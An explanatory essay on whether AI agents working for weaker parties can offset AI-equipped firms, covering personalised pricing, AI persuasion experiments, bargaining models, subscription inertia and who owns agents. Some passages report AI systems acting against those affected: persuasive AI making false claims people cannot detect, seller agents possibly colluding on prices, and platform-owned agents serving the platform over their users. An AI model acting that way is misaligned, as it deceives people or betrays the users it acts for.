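# Can AI agents acting for weaker parties restore balance against AI-equipped incumbents?

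## What AI gives large organisations and what an agent could change

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for someone, such as searching, bargaining, buying or filing a claim. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) treats agents as delegates rather than tools, because the user hands over a goal and the agent works out the steps. A spreadsheet can help a tenant calculate what a landlord owes, but an agent could write to the landlord, deal with the reply, and file with a tribunal if the landlord doesn't pay.

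Large organisations already use AI to set prices, screen claims and applications, write persuasive messages and, in some cases, bargain with small suppliers. Many of these organisations are incumbents, meaning large firms or state bodies that already set the terms on which others deal with them. The weaker party, usually a consumer, worker, small firm or citizen, has less information, skill, scale or choice.

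People disagree about what happens once the weaker party has an agent too. Optimists expect cheap agents to give ordinary people help that only the well-off could buy before. Sceptics expect the better-equipped side to stay ahead by having better agents and more of them. Others think agents will do little without organisation and law to support them. This is roughly the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's idea of "countervailing power", organised power that arises on one side of a market to check power on the other.

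### The starting imbalance

Most people will first encounter this in pricing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, defines personalised pricing as using personal data to set a price based on what the company thinks an individual will pay. Critics call it surveillance pricing. Nobody outside the companies knows how common it is. In October 2026 the FTC (2026) ordered nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to hand over details of their practices. *FTC probes whether major US companies charge customers different prices* (Sinkewicz, 2026) named Delta, Uber and Walmart among the nine.

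Outsiders can test only what appears on the screen. In March and April 2026, volunteers for Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, looked up the same Uber and Lyft rides within a few minutes of each other. Prices on all 30 routes fell into at least two groups, and the median gap between the lowest and highest groups was about 50%. On one route in Kansas City, 55 people got 29 different prices.

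That is a large spread, but it doesn't prove tailoring. Uber told CBS News, for *Traffic, distance and algorithms?*, that it "does not personalize prices, period" and that the supposedly identical trips actually differed and were priced as market conditions changed. Lyft also denied personalizing prices. When CBS had eight people in one room request five rides at the same moment, the price differences were often a couple of cents. Part of the dispute, though, is over whether discounts count as personalized pricing. According to Consumer Reports, both companies acknowledge using personal data for discounts and promotions. A rider pays the same for a $25 fare with $5 off as for a $20 fare, and Consumer Federation of America's *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices* (2026) counts targeted discounts as a form of surveillance pricing.

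The grocery evidence has a similar gap. For Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), researchers had shoppers fill identical baskets on the delivery platform Instacart at the same time. Among the 193 shoppers whose data they could use, 74% of items appeared at more than one price, and basket totals varied by about 7%. But neither shopping history nor age, race, gender or income explained who paid more. Instacart said it offered the prices at random, and it ended the tests that December (Fortune, 2025). So this was price testing and probably not tailoring. Sellers still learned from thousands of carts what prices people would accept, which no shopper could see. Instacart said in its own marketing that shoppers did not know they were in an experiment.

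Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, report the firmest numbers on the effect of tailored prices. They worked with ZipRecruiter, a recruitment site that sells to businesses, to quote random prices to new customers. They then trained a model on who bought and used it to set a price for each customer from features such as firm size. A second experiment on new customers confirmed the predicted gains. Tailored prices raised expected profit by 19% over the best single price. Buyers as a group lost, but more than 60% of them did better than under that single price because the model charged many smaller firms less.

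Most buyers came out ahead compared with a price of $327, the most profitable single price. ZipRecruiter had been charging $99, and moving to $327 would by itself have raised profit by 55%.

A study of taxi rides in Prague found a similar pattern. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* summarises work by Nicholas Buchholz and colleagues on 1.9 million ride requests to Liftago, a platform where drivers bid and riders choose. The economists modelled what would happen if Liftago set fares itself. Charging every rider the same fare for a given trip nearly tripled its profit and reduced riders' gains by about a third. Tailoring fares to individual riders raised profit by about 8% more and reduced riders' total gains by another 2–3%, though it left 62.5% of them better off. The riders least sensitive to price and waiting lost roughly half their gains. In both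 markets the seller made more from setting prices than from tailoring them to individuals, so an agent that only hides its user's data would address the smaller part of the problem.

Persuasion is the other advantage that researchers have measured well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated a policy stance from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. AI moved them 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare. In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. AI raised donations by 21.3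 pence on average, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the same charity for years.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It sent 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed it to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. Persuasion correlated most closely with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and recipients could hardly tell the false claims from the true ones.

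These results have limits. Participants were paid to sit through a conversation lasting a median of 14 minutes, which few customers would do for a company. Five to ten months later, the effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The experiments also pitted AI against humans, and nobody played a large firm. Applying the results to incumbents depends on the further point that they are the ones with the money and customer contact to put such a system in front of millions of people. Finally, the experiments measured how people fare alone, without an agent to check the claims as they arrive.

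### A model of the bargain

A small piece of bargaining theory helps to sort out what an agent could do about any of this. A buyer values a good at v, and supplying it costs the seller c. The total gain from the deal, v − c, is the surplus. Each side also has an outside option, which is whatever it gets if there is no deal, worth d_b to the buyer and d_s to the seller. What remains after both outside options is the part they really bargain over. The buyer's share of that part is the bargaining weight β, a number between 0 and 1 that stands for skill, patience and persistence. The buyer then gains

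d_b + β(v − c − d_b − d_s)

and the price is v minus that gain. (Economists know this as the Nash bargaining solution with unequal weights.) If the two outside options together exceed v − c, there is no deal, because at least one side does better elsewhere.

Suppose v = 100 and c = 60, so the surplus is 40, and the seller's outside option is zero. If a rival offers the same good at 75, the buyer's outside option is 100 − 75 = 25.

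| Buyer's situation | β | Rival offer | Buyer's gain | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak bargainer | 0.3 | none | 12 | 88 |
| Even bargainer | 0.5 | none | 20 | 80 |
| Weak bargainer with an alternative | 0.3 | 75 | 29.5 | 70.5 |
| No bargaining weight | 0 | none | 0 | 100 |
| No bargaining weight, with an alternative | 0 | 75 | 25 | 75 |

An agent that bargains better raises β. A large increase, from 0.3 to 0.5, saves the buyer 8. Finding the rival offer saves 17.5, even if the agent bargains no better. Without the rival offer, the buyer would need a β of about 0.74 to save as much. Better bargaining also saves less once the buyer has a good alternative. With the rival offer at 75, raising β from 0.3 to 0.5 saves only another 3, because there is less left to bargain over.

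The price of 70.5 depends on the bargaining model. In other bargaining theories, an alternative affects the price only if it is better than the deal the buyer would have got anyway, and the seller then only has to match it, which gives a price of 75. Finding the rival still helps the buyer more than haggling better, saving 13 rather than 8.

Searching for a better offer helps only if there is a rival to find. One rider in the CBS test would have paid nearly $60 less for a trip to Newport Beach by switching from Uber to Lyft. The rider could not have got that saving by haggling, because the Uber app doesn't negotiate fares. Someone dealing with the only benefits office in the country cannot switch. Their d_b stays at zero, which leaves only β, and β may also be close to zero if the office simply announces its terms.

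An agent can help in a third way, which the formula leaves out, by making it worthwhile to act at all. Suppose that getting the price down from 100 to 88 takes an evening of emails, and the buyer values the evening at 15. A sensible buyer pays 100. If an agent can haggle equally well for 1, the buyer ends up 11 ahead. For small refunds, billing errors and forms that people abandon halfway, most of the financial gain plausibly comes from this effect, because the weaker party's usual mistake is never to start.

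In the model, tailored pricing depends on what the seller knows. The highest price in the table, 100, applies when the seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and knows that v is 100. A seller who has to guess v will usually pick a price that leaves some buyers with a gain, and personal data improves the guess. The FTC mentions private browsing and virtual private networks as ways for informed buyers to avoid higher personalised prices, and an agent could take such measures by default.

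An agent could also do the reverse and leave its user with a lower β than the user had alone. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) identifies a new leak, in which an agent that faithfully acts out its user's persona while shopping can reveal through its behaviour what that user would pay. Ben Winters calls agents "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing" in the Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends*.

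Persuasion changes v, or at least the buyer's belief about v. Suppose a sales system convinces the buyer that a good worth 100 is worth 120. At β = 0.3, the buyer pays 102, expecting a gain of 18, but actually loses 2. Better haggling would reduce the loss, but the buyer needed someone to check the claims.

### What would count as balance

"Restoring balance" has at least three meanings, and an agent can deliver one without the others.

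Restoring balance can mean giving the weaker party a larger share of the surplus. In the example, the weak bargainer gets 12 of the 40, or 30%, and the rival offer raises that to about 74%. This is the natural meaning for anyone worried about power, because it compares the two sides directly.

Restoring balance can also mean making the weaker party better off in absolute terms. Suppose AI cuts the seller's cost from 60 to 40 but also makes the seller a tougher bargainer, so that the buyer's share of the surplus, β, falls from 0.3 to 0.25. The surplus is now 60 and the buyer gains 15, which is 3 more than before, while the seller's gain rises from 28 to 45. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether one cares about the buyer's share or the amount the buyer gains. Conversely, if two agents arguing with each other use up half of the original surplus of 40, an even split leaves the buyer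 with 10, which is a bigger share than before but less money. The two measures also diverged for ZipRecruiter's customers, since under tailored prices buyers as a group kept less while most individual buyers paid less.

The last meaning is being able to contest a decision. The rules determine whether someone refused housing benefit is entitled to it, so she is not bargaining with the state over how to split a surplus. She needs to find out why the office refused, send any missing documents, and get somebody to look again. Sharp and colleagues think that widely available agents could fill in forms and pursue entitlements, reducing paperwork that falls hardest on people with lower incomes. They also warn that richer people with premium agents could get better results from the same offices.

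A good price does not create this kind of balance, because even a rider who gets the cheapest of the 29 fares in Kansas City cannot learn how the app arrived at it. Consumer Reports wants the law to make companies explain how they set prices. The FTC says it has no authority to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances, but that firms may be breaking the law if they don't tell customers how their data affects a price. An agent can ask for an explanation on its user's behalf, but it cannot make the company give one.

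## The case that cheap agents restore balance

The optimistic view starts from an advantage that companies have over individuals, who

 must judge each offer on their own. Companies can spread the cost of working out how to sell something over many customers. Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, describes this in notes that the economist Tyler Cowen posted as *The economics of agents* (2026). Collison calls companies "in some sense the original superintelligence" and gives the example of the overpriced insurance offered at the end of a travel booking. If a travel site spends $1 million working out how best to sell that insurance, the work costs ten cents a customer over ten million bookings, while each customer has only a minute to consider the offer.

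An agent would give customers the same economy of scale. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that developers can build an agent once and then copy it for almost nothing. The title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the cost of using markets shapes how firms organise themselves. That cost includes learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. Most of it is human time, which agents could replace with cheap computing. If firms profit mainly because their customers are short of time and attention, cheap agents should reduce those profits.

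### What agents make cheap

Lionel Page (2026), in *Will AI stop us getting ripped off?*, cites the economist Peter Diamond's result that even small search costs can let firms charge monopoly prices. Suppose every shop charges $75 and checking another shop costs a buyer $2. Any shop can raise its price to $76 without losing the buyers who have already walked in. Once all of them charge $76, each can go to $77, and so on up to the monopoly price. If the search cost falls to two cents, each increase is smaller, but prices still reach the same level. This stops happening when enough buyers see several prices at once, because a shop can then win them by undercutting its rivals. An agent can put its user in that position by asking twenty sellers for quotes at the same time.

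Search costs have less dramatic effects in other models. In *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026), Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues find that when similar firms set their own prices, lower search costs either help consumers or have no effect on them.

Agents can also read contracts, which almost nobody does. Page cites a study of 48,154 visitors to 90 software companies, in which only 0.1–0.2% of potential buyers opened the licence agreement for at least one second. Knowing the terms also helps after the sale. A stern lawyer's letter used to be the standard way to end a dispute, and according to *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, ordinary people can now produce one themselves.

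Choosing a tariff is a harder version of the same problem, because the customer has to predict their own behaviour. Shahidi and colleagues think agents may do most good where firms profit when customers predict wrongly, and they cite Michael Grubb's research on phone contracts. Suppose one plan costs $30 with 10 gigabytes included and $5 for each extra gigabyte, and another costs $45 with no limit. A customer who expects to use 10 gigabytes but uses 16 pays $60 on the first plan. An agent that has read last year's bills would choose the second, and would not need to negotiate.

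Page also describes how Theo Miller, a Forbes writer, subscribed to the *New York Times* online but could cancel only by phone. He never got round to calling, and the payments stopped only when someone stole his credit card.

In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used payment card replacements to estimate how much sellers gain from subscribers' inertia. When a bank replaces a card, subscribers usually have to enter the new details, so they must decide whether to stay subscribed. Using data from a large US card network, they found that cancellations of ten subscription services jumped in the month of replacement. If forgetfulness explains the jump, they estimate that subscribers make an active choice in only about 18% of ordinary months and that inertia raises sellers' revenue by 87% on average, ranging from 14% to more than 200% across services. If the hassle of cancelling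 explains it instead, the average revenue increase is 120%. Both estimates hold prices and sign-ups fixed.

Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car-rental market in which language models played the renters, assistants and sellers. The contract included an optional extra that renters had to cancel by a deadline. The simulated renters read the terms on 82.5% of days, far more than real people would, yet cancelled in time on only 36% of rentals. An assistant with permission to cancel raised that to 97%. An assistant that could only give advice and set reminders reached 93%, though real renters might not follow its prompts as reliably. Since the renters were already reading the contract, the assistant's value in this market came from getting the extra cancelled on time.

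The same logic applies to claiming refunds, although *Cheap Compute, Multiplying Contract Disputes* expects firms to reply with bots of their own.

Bargaining rewards patience, which agents have in abundance. In Ariel Rubinstein's standard model, two sides take turns making offers and delay costs both of them. If delay costs the buyer at a rate r_b and the seller at a rate r_s, and the offers follow quickly, the buyer's share of the surplus is

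r_s / (r_b + r_s)

A buyer who loses three times as much from delay as the seller gets a quarter of the surplus. If an agent reduces the buyer's loss to the seller's level, the buyer gets half. But if both sides use agents and their losses fall by the same proportion, the buyer still gets a quarter.

Someone whose lease ends on Friday is also still in a hurry, however patient their agent is. Shahidi and colleagues suggest starting early and running many negotiations at once. They imagine an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental.

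The last mechanism is pooled experience. People might buy a house once a decade, often from a seller represented by a professional who handles sales every week. In LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, Shahidi says people hire intermediaries partly because "they've done that kind of transaction many more times than the consumer ever will". An agent that draws on millions of past deals could give every user that experience.

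This depends on what the agents' records contain. Lucier and colleagues use the example of hiring a caterer. If the shared record shows why each enquiry failed, later customers learn which caterers are often busy and which can't handle a particular diet. If it shows only that the enquiry failed, customers may stop considering caterers who would have suited many people. In that case, agents that ask more thorough questions can leave customers worse off in the long run.

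### Better products, or just better value

Collison thinks the biggest effect may be on what companies make. A firm can win customers by having a better product or by being the one they see first. If people always spent at least ten hours researching a purchase, he suggests, improving the product would pay better relative to advertising and placement fees, which he calls "a kind of structural subsidy for product quality". Shahidi and colleagues likewise expect firms to get a clearer signal of what people want, rather than what marketing can persuade them to buy.

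Careful buyers don't always choose the better product, though. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2021) analyses an experiment in which the ticket site StubHub showed some buyers the fees upfront. Those buyers bought fewer tickets and chose worse seats. Sellers also listed better tickets when the site hid the fees. Clear prices seem to have favoured value for money, which is good for buyers but isn't quite what Collison predicts.

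Someone also has to produce the information about quality. Collison expects this information to become more valuable, but its producers may not get paid. In a test for *AI shopping assistants are cutting reviewers out of the sale* (Pachal, 2026), Meta's assistant Muse used reviewers' research and then sent the sale to shops that don't pay the reviewers. This was only one test of one assistant, but if the result is typical, agents could end up with fewer good reviews to read.

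### Who pays when people stop forgetting

Collison says he isn't sure who will gain overall. People who forget to cancel subscriptions subsidise people who remember, and that subsidy would end if agents cancelled the forgotten subscriptions.

Take a service with 100 subscribers paying $10 a month. Sixty of them use it and 40 have forgotten it. Each active user costs $4 to serve and the fixed costs are $760, so total costs are 60 × 4 + 760 = $1,000. Revenue is also $1,000, and the firm breaks even. (Forgetting raises this firm's revenue by 67%, somewhat less than the average that Einav and colleagues estimate.)

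Now agents cancel for the 40. Costs stay at $1,000, because those people weren't using anything, but only 60 customers are left to cover them. The break-even price rises to 1,000 / 60 = $16.67. The 40 save $400 in total at the expense of the other 60, who pay $400 more, and the firm still breaks even.

Suppose instead that the fixed costs were only $360, so the $400 was profit. After the cancellations, the firm takes in $600 and spends $600, so it can survive at the old price of $10.

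Who gains from agents depends on competition. A firm that can survive at $10 doesn't have to charge $10. But a firm with no close rivals was presumably already charging what suited it, and losing the customers who never noticed the price gives it, if anything, a reason to charge less. Where competition had already eliminated the profit, someone has to cover the missing $400. Agents therefore take money from firms that were making large profits from inattention, but mostly move it between customers where firms were only breaking even.

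The effect also depends on who has an agent. If agents cancel for only 20 of the 40, 80 people share the $1,000 and the price becomes $12.50. The 20 who still forget now pay $2.50 more for something they don't use. If they are the people who can't afford an agent, the change is regressive.

Huang and Xiao built their simulated market to test this worry. The sellers charged about $70 a day for cars that cost them $80, and made up the difference with a refuelling charge and the optional extra. Half the renters then got assistants. When sellers couldn't change their behaviour, those renters saved $13.70 a day. Once sellers could respond, they raised their daily rates by $4.40 and the saving fell to $8.70. About $3.70 of that came from making sure the renter got a car, which sellers had little reason to oppose.

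A simpler version of the market, which used fixed rules instead of language models, had predicted that renters without assistants would pay $3.60 a day more. In the full simulation they paid $0.38 more, with a margin of error of $0.94, because sellers had cut or dropped their fees for all renters. But in a variant where sellers relied heavily on fees and often obstructed cancellation, renters without assistants paid $5.60 more. Simulated sellers may not behave like real ones, so the worry remains reasonable for markets where hidden fees are large and firms fight to keep them.

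### Why price differences survived the internet

Many economists made a similar prediction about the internet. According to Shahidi and colleagues, they expected it to eliminate price differences, because shoppers could compare sellers in seconds and sellers would have to undercut one another, but price differences mostly persisted.

One explanation is that the internet made searching faster, but people still had to do it. As people become more productive, an hour of their time is worth more, so they still give up a lot by spending an evening comparing prices, even if they can cover more shops. If that is right, the important difference between agents and the internet is that agents do the searching themselves.

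But products also differ, and easier search helps buyers find exactly what they want, so they may pay more for it. This effect remains when an agent does the searching. Shahidi and colleagues cite work on used books online, and warn that agents could strengthen the effect by matching people to products even better.

Higher prices needn't leave buyers worse off. Someone who pays $80 for a book worth $100 to them gains $20, while someone who pays $100 for the edition they wanted, worth $130 to them, gains $30. But Lucier and colleagues find that more informative search sometimes weakens competition enough to reduce consumers' gains. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models a shopping agent that can push a platform's prices down or up. So the optimists have a good reply about search costs, but it doesn't follow that prices will converge or even fall.

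### Making prices harder to compare

Sellers can also fight back. Page borrows the word "confusopoly" from the cartoonist Scott Adams for markets like mobile phones and insurance, whose offers are too different for customers to compare easily. Doctorow (2026) makes a stronger objection in *Agents vs ecommerce*, arguing that online shops make money from late fees and opaque prices, so they don't want software to be able to read their sites. He concludes that shopping agents work only if sellers put aside their own interests, and that sellers won't do this.

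Birch (2026) argues in *There's No Such Thing As "Small Print" Anymore* that the same business models are finished, because bots will read and compare every insurance policy. In Birch's favor, software can get through a contract that would exhaust a person. Sellers also don't act as a bloc, and a cheap seller benefits from being easy to read because agents will send it customers. In Huang and Xiao's market, sellers charged no fees about a fifth of the time once assistants arrived, and almost never without them. Doctorow's argument is stronger where a few firms dominate and no cheap rival is waiting.

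*Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) tested whether a language model can see through complicated prices. Two simulated sellers each chose a markup and one of three ways to write the same fees. The plainest version stated the rules directly, and the most awkward used annual and per-100-unit figures that the buyer had to convert. The AI buyer picked a best offer 84% of the time with a calculator, but only 69% of the time without one, even when the correct total was printed beside each offer.

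Ning then worked out which prices and descriptions would be profitable for sellers facing each kind of buyer. In the worst outcome consistent with sellers' incentives, consumers now gained more with printed totals (53 units) than with the calculator (33 units). How often a buyer makes mistakes matters less than whether sellers can profit from them. The ranking is uncertain, because the advantage of printed totals ranged from −13 to 34 when Ning recalculated it on resampled scenarios. Still, an agent that does well on today's price lists could do noticeably worse once sellers have written new ones for it.

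Sellers can also create obstacles that an assistant can't overcome by reading. When Huang and Xiao's simulated sellers accepted cancellations only by phone, as the *New York Times* did with Miller, timely cancellation with an assistant fell to 13%. Few sellers did this in the main simulation, but half put up some kind of obstacle in the variant with large fees.

### Agents that reveal what their users would pay

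An agent needs to know what its user wants. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to tell trusted agents far more than they now tell shops, and some of this will reach sellers, who can use it to tailor prices. *When Agents Shop for You* calls unintended disclosure of this kind "preference leakage". This leakage could be worse than ordinary tracking, because browsing history only hints at the most a person would pay, while what an agent says to a seller may reveal something closer to the actual figure.

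Agents can also withhold information, and Shahidi and colleagues expect them to do so when it gets a better price. That assumes the agent is on the user's side, and Collison admits that much of his argument depends on this.

Some economists argue that tailored prices aren't always bad for buyers. Dubé and Misra found in pricing experiments at ZipRecruiter that tailored prices left most customers better off than the most profitable single price would have. John Cochrane argues in Freedom Frequency's *Should AI Decide What You Pay?* (2026) that such prices can improve efficiency and help businesses cover fixed costs.

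For example, suppose 30 of the subscription service's 60 active users value it at $30 and the other 30 value it at $12. When the price rises to $16.67, the second group leaves, and the remaining 30 have to pay $29.33 each to keep the service going. If the firm could instead charge the second group $11, everyone would stay and the first group would pay only $22.33, leaving both groups better off. A firm with no rivals would be more likely to charge them $30 and $12 and keep the difference. To offer the lower prices, the firm also has to know which users value the service at $30, and a loyal agent would hide that information.

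A rival seller is probably the better protection. In the earlier bargaining example, once the buyer's agent finds the same good at 75, the seller can charge at most 75, no matter how much the agent has revealed about its user. Even a rival that knows how much the buyer is willing to pay has a reason to undercut the seller, as long as the price is above the rival's own costs.

That reason no longer holds if the sellers collude. Cowen expects sellers' agents to try this, possibly without the sellers intending it, and thinks the law may have no simple way to stop them. But he notes that collusion tends to break down, so he predicts that some prices will climb for a while and then suddenly drop.

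## The case that the stronger side keeps its lead

Pessimists expect companies' own agents to offset much of what agents do for ordinary people, because the outcome of a contest depends on the two sides' relative strength. In Rubinstein's bargaining model, for example, agents that cut both sides' cost of delay by the same proportion leave the split unchanged. Richer parties can also buy better agents, and more of them. Finally, the companies that people want help against may own the agents that most people use.

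### When only relative strength counts

Games give a clean example of relative strength. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 programs to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A program with twice its opponent's computing power won about two-thirds of the time. Jones noticed that this matches a simple lottery in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the highest number wins. In that lottery, a side that puts in effort a against an opponent's effort b wins with probability

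a / (a + b)

If both sides multiply their effort by a hundred, their chances of winning stay the same, as pessimists point out. But a lead can shrink without disappearing. Suppose each side's chance of winning a dispute equals its share of the total effort. If a company puts in 100 units and a customer puts in 1, the customer wins about 1% of the time. If agents raise the company's effort to 1,000 and the customer's to 100, the company is still ten times stronger, but the customer wins about 9% of the time.

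Performance in Hex also has a ceiling, because more computing power can't improve a program that already plays perfectly. On a nine-by-nine board, Jones's programs reached perfect play in about three hours on a single graphics card, but each step up in board size multiplied the computing power required by about seven. Disputes may work similarly. An appeal against a parking fine has only a few good moves, and a cheap agent may soon be able to find them all, while a dispute over a commercial lease gives the side with the better agent more room to gain an advantage.

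Many of the gains that optimists expect don't depend on winning a contest against the other side's agent. A cheaper rival offer limits what a seller can charge, however well the seller's agent argues, and an agent can cancel an optional extra before the deadline without persuading anyone. But a company can turn cancelling into a contest by making customers phone to cancel and having a persuasive AI answer the call.

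### Better agents and more of them

Sharp and colleagues use the term "agentic inequality" for differences in power and outcomes that come from unequal availability, quality and quantity of agents. An agent is available to a user if it is on the market, the user can afford it, and it works in the user's language. Quality includes reasoning, speed, reliability, temperament and access to tools. Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning and tools to matter most, because an agent that can't reach a bank account or a booking system can only give advice. Even if reasoning becomes cheap, banks and software companies could still decide which agents may connect. Quantity matters because a user with many agents can try many approaches at once.

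They argue that unequal access to AI agents differs from earlier digital divides in two ways. First, people with better computers still had to do the work themselves, whereas someone with a thousand agents is closer to directing a workforce. Second, agents may compete directly with one another, so a tenant may get a worse deal if the landlord's agent improves, whereas a student's old laptop works just as well after a classmate gets a new one.

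Directing a workforce is less new for large companies, which already had call centres and legal departments. They can now add capacity without hiring anyone, but their customers can delegate this kind of work for the first time. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, accept early evidence that weaker agents lose predictably to stronger ones, but they also think agents could reduce other inequalities.

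Whether better agents keep their advantage depends on the measure. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) compare leading models, whose developers spend ever more on training, with models whose developers have a fixed budget. Both kinds benefit from better chips and methods. The researchers prove that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of tasks completed. It can last forever on measures without a limit.

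Suppose a cheap agent's success rate at filing refund claims rises from 80% to 98%, while a premium agent's rises from 98% to 99.9%. The gap falls from 18 percentage points to about 2, but the premium agent goes from making a tenth as many mistakes as the cheap one to making a twentieth as many. A customer with one claim will barely notice the remaining gap, but for an insurer processing a million claims it is the difference between 20,000 mistakes and 1,000. Extra reliability is therefore worth more to the large organisation, although the customer doesn't lose anything just because the insurer makes fewer mistakes. Extra reliability is also expensive, since halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much computing power in training, according to a common estimate used by Fogelson and colleagues.

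An agent that is good enough to deal with a human clerk may not be good enough once the office replaces the clerk with its own agent. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a budget smartphone can now beat a world chess champion. The phone would still struggle against a stronger chess program on a bigger machine. If the best bid takes everything, as with a government contract, the side with even a tiny lead could win every time. A small disadvantage usually matters less in haggling over a price, since a slightly worse negotiator can still get a deal that is only slightly worse.

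Fogelson and colleagues find that even on measures where the gap eventually closes, it generally widens first, and closing it may take a long time.

Many weak agents can replace one strong agent for some jobs. If three weak agents each spot a billing error 60% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one will spot it 94% of the time. If all three miss the same errors, the figure stays at 60%. According to Sharp and colleagues, recent experiments show that groups of limited agents can outperform a more advanced one if they use different models, prompts or tools, but that adding near-identical agents soon stops helping much.

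More thinking time can also make up for a weaker model. In the board game Hex, Jones found that a program with a tenth of the training could play as well if it did about fifteen times as much searching during play. This helps a patient customer with a cheap agent and a fixed task, but it helps less against a company that can run many strong agents and also let them think longer.

### A $20 fee and a million customers

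Even if everyone had equally good agents, companies would have another reason to put in more effort than their customers. Suppose a company adds a hidden $20 fee to a million customers' bills. The fee is worth $20 million to the company but at most $20 to each customer. The company could therefore sensibly spend millions on wording the fee, building a bot to defend it and fighting test cases, while no customer would sensibly spend more than $20 to get the money back.

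Legal scholars described this problem long before AI agents. Rosenberg (2000), in *Mass Tort Class Actions*, argued that defendants in mass injury cases already fight as a "de facto class action", because they can invest once in questions that every claim shares. Rosenberg and Spier (2014), in *Incentives to Invest in Litigation and the Superiority of the Class Action*, model this with the same lottery rule that Jones later noticed in Hex. Each side's chance of winning is its share of the spending, but the company's spending counts in every case, while each claimant's counts only in their own. If N people claim separately, each wins with probability

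1 / (1 + N)

Two claimants each win a third of the time, a hundred each win about 1% of the time, and a million each win about one time in a million. Customers who expect to lose spend almost nothing, so in the model the company needs to spend only about $20 in total, rather than millions, to beat them.

Lowering the cost of effort doesn't help customers much. Even if agents made every customer's dollar go a thousand times further and did nothing for the company, each customer would still win only about one time in a thousand. The defendant's advantage comes from making one spending decision for all the claims together and, as Rosenberg and Spier stress, is "due not to its relative wealth".

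However, an agent provider with a million users can spread its costs in the same way. It could spend $1 million, or $1 per user, finding the fee and preparing the best complaint. Ad blockers show that the weaker side can share work on this scale. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe how a small group of volunteers maintained EasyList, a public list of rules for recognising adverts. By one estimate, the ad blocker Adblock Plus alone had about 100 million users by the late 2010s.

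Sharing work isn't always enough, though. In Rosenberg and Spier's model, N claimants who can copy one another's work for free still win only 1/(1 + N) of the time, because each spends no more than their own claim justifies and hopes somebody else will pay. If one decision-maker controls the spending on all one million claims, the customers and the company each spend $5 million, and the customers win half the time.

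An agent provider may fall in between. If it keeps 10% of what it recovers, it has $2 million at stake against the company's $20 million, and under the same lottery rule it wins one time in eleven. Splitting the customers between providers has a similar effect. Ten providers with 100,000 users each would also win one time in eleven if they fought separately, even if each valued every dollar its users could recover as its own. So competition between providers should keep agents cheap, but it could also weaken each provider in a fight with a large company.

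The lottery rule probably makes the customers' position look too bleak. It assumes that spending alone determines who wins, but a judge who can see that a fee is illegal may not care how much the company spent defending it. Customers also don't have to fight the fee, because a provider that finds it can send its users to another seller, if there is one. The company may then lose much more than $20 per customer.

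### Who will own the agents

The reply about pooled costs depends on the provider being on the customers' side. This is least likely with a platform-provided agent, which comes from the firm on whose site or system the deal takes place. A user-controlled agent is chosen by the user, works across many sites and answers to the user. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) call user-controlled agents "agent advocates" in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*. Their term "platform agents" is broader than platform-provided agents. It covers any agent controlled by a dominant online intermediary or by a company hoping to become one, and they place OpenAI in the latter group.

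Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to be the default. Companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft already have users and data on how those users get things done. They have spent billions on AI and want a return, and they can buy or undercut smaller rivals. The newer AI companies that could unseat them have a strong incentive to take over their dominant position rather than end it. Users may accept this because a familiar company's agent is convenient. After a few years, the agent will have so much information about its user that switching would mean much worse service.

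If this is right, people could still lose even with excellent agents. For example, a shop that owns a shopping agent has little reason to let the agent find a cheaper rival, even if the agent is able to.

It is too early to say that platforms have won. Pattison and colleagues describe tools such as OpenClaw, which let people run an agent through a browser that is already logged in to their accounts. But they worry that platforms will block outside agents and push people towards in-house ones. Even the threat of blocking could discourage investment in agents. In the economic model in *Delegation Rights* (2026), users and agent makers have less reason to invest when a platform controls access, because they have no protected fallback if negotiations fail.

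Independent ownership doesn't guarantee loyalty either. Kapoor and colleagues concede that companies offering user-controlled agents face the same profit incentives and may change direction. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) also warns that a proprietary agent could become the new gatekeeper. This has happened to some extent with ad blockers. In 2011 Eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, started letting "non-intrusive" adverts through by default and charging larger advertisers to be included, as Gamba and colleagues recount.

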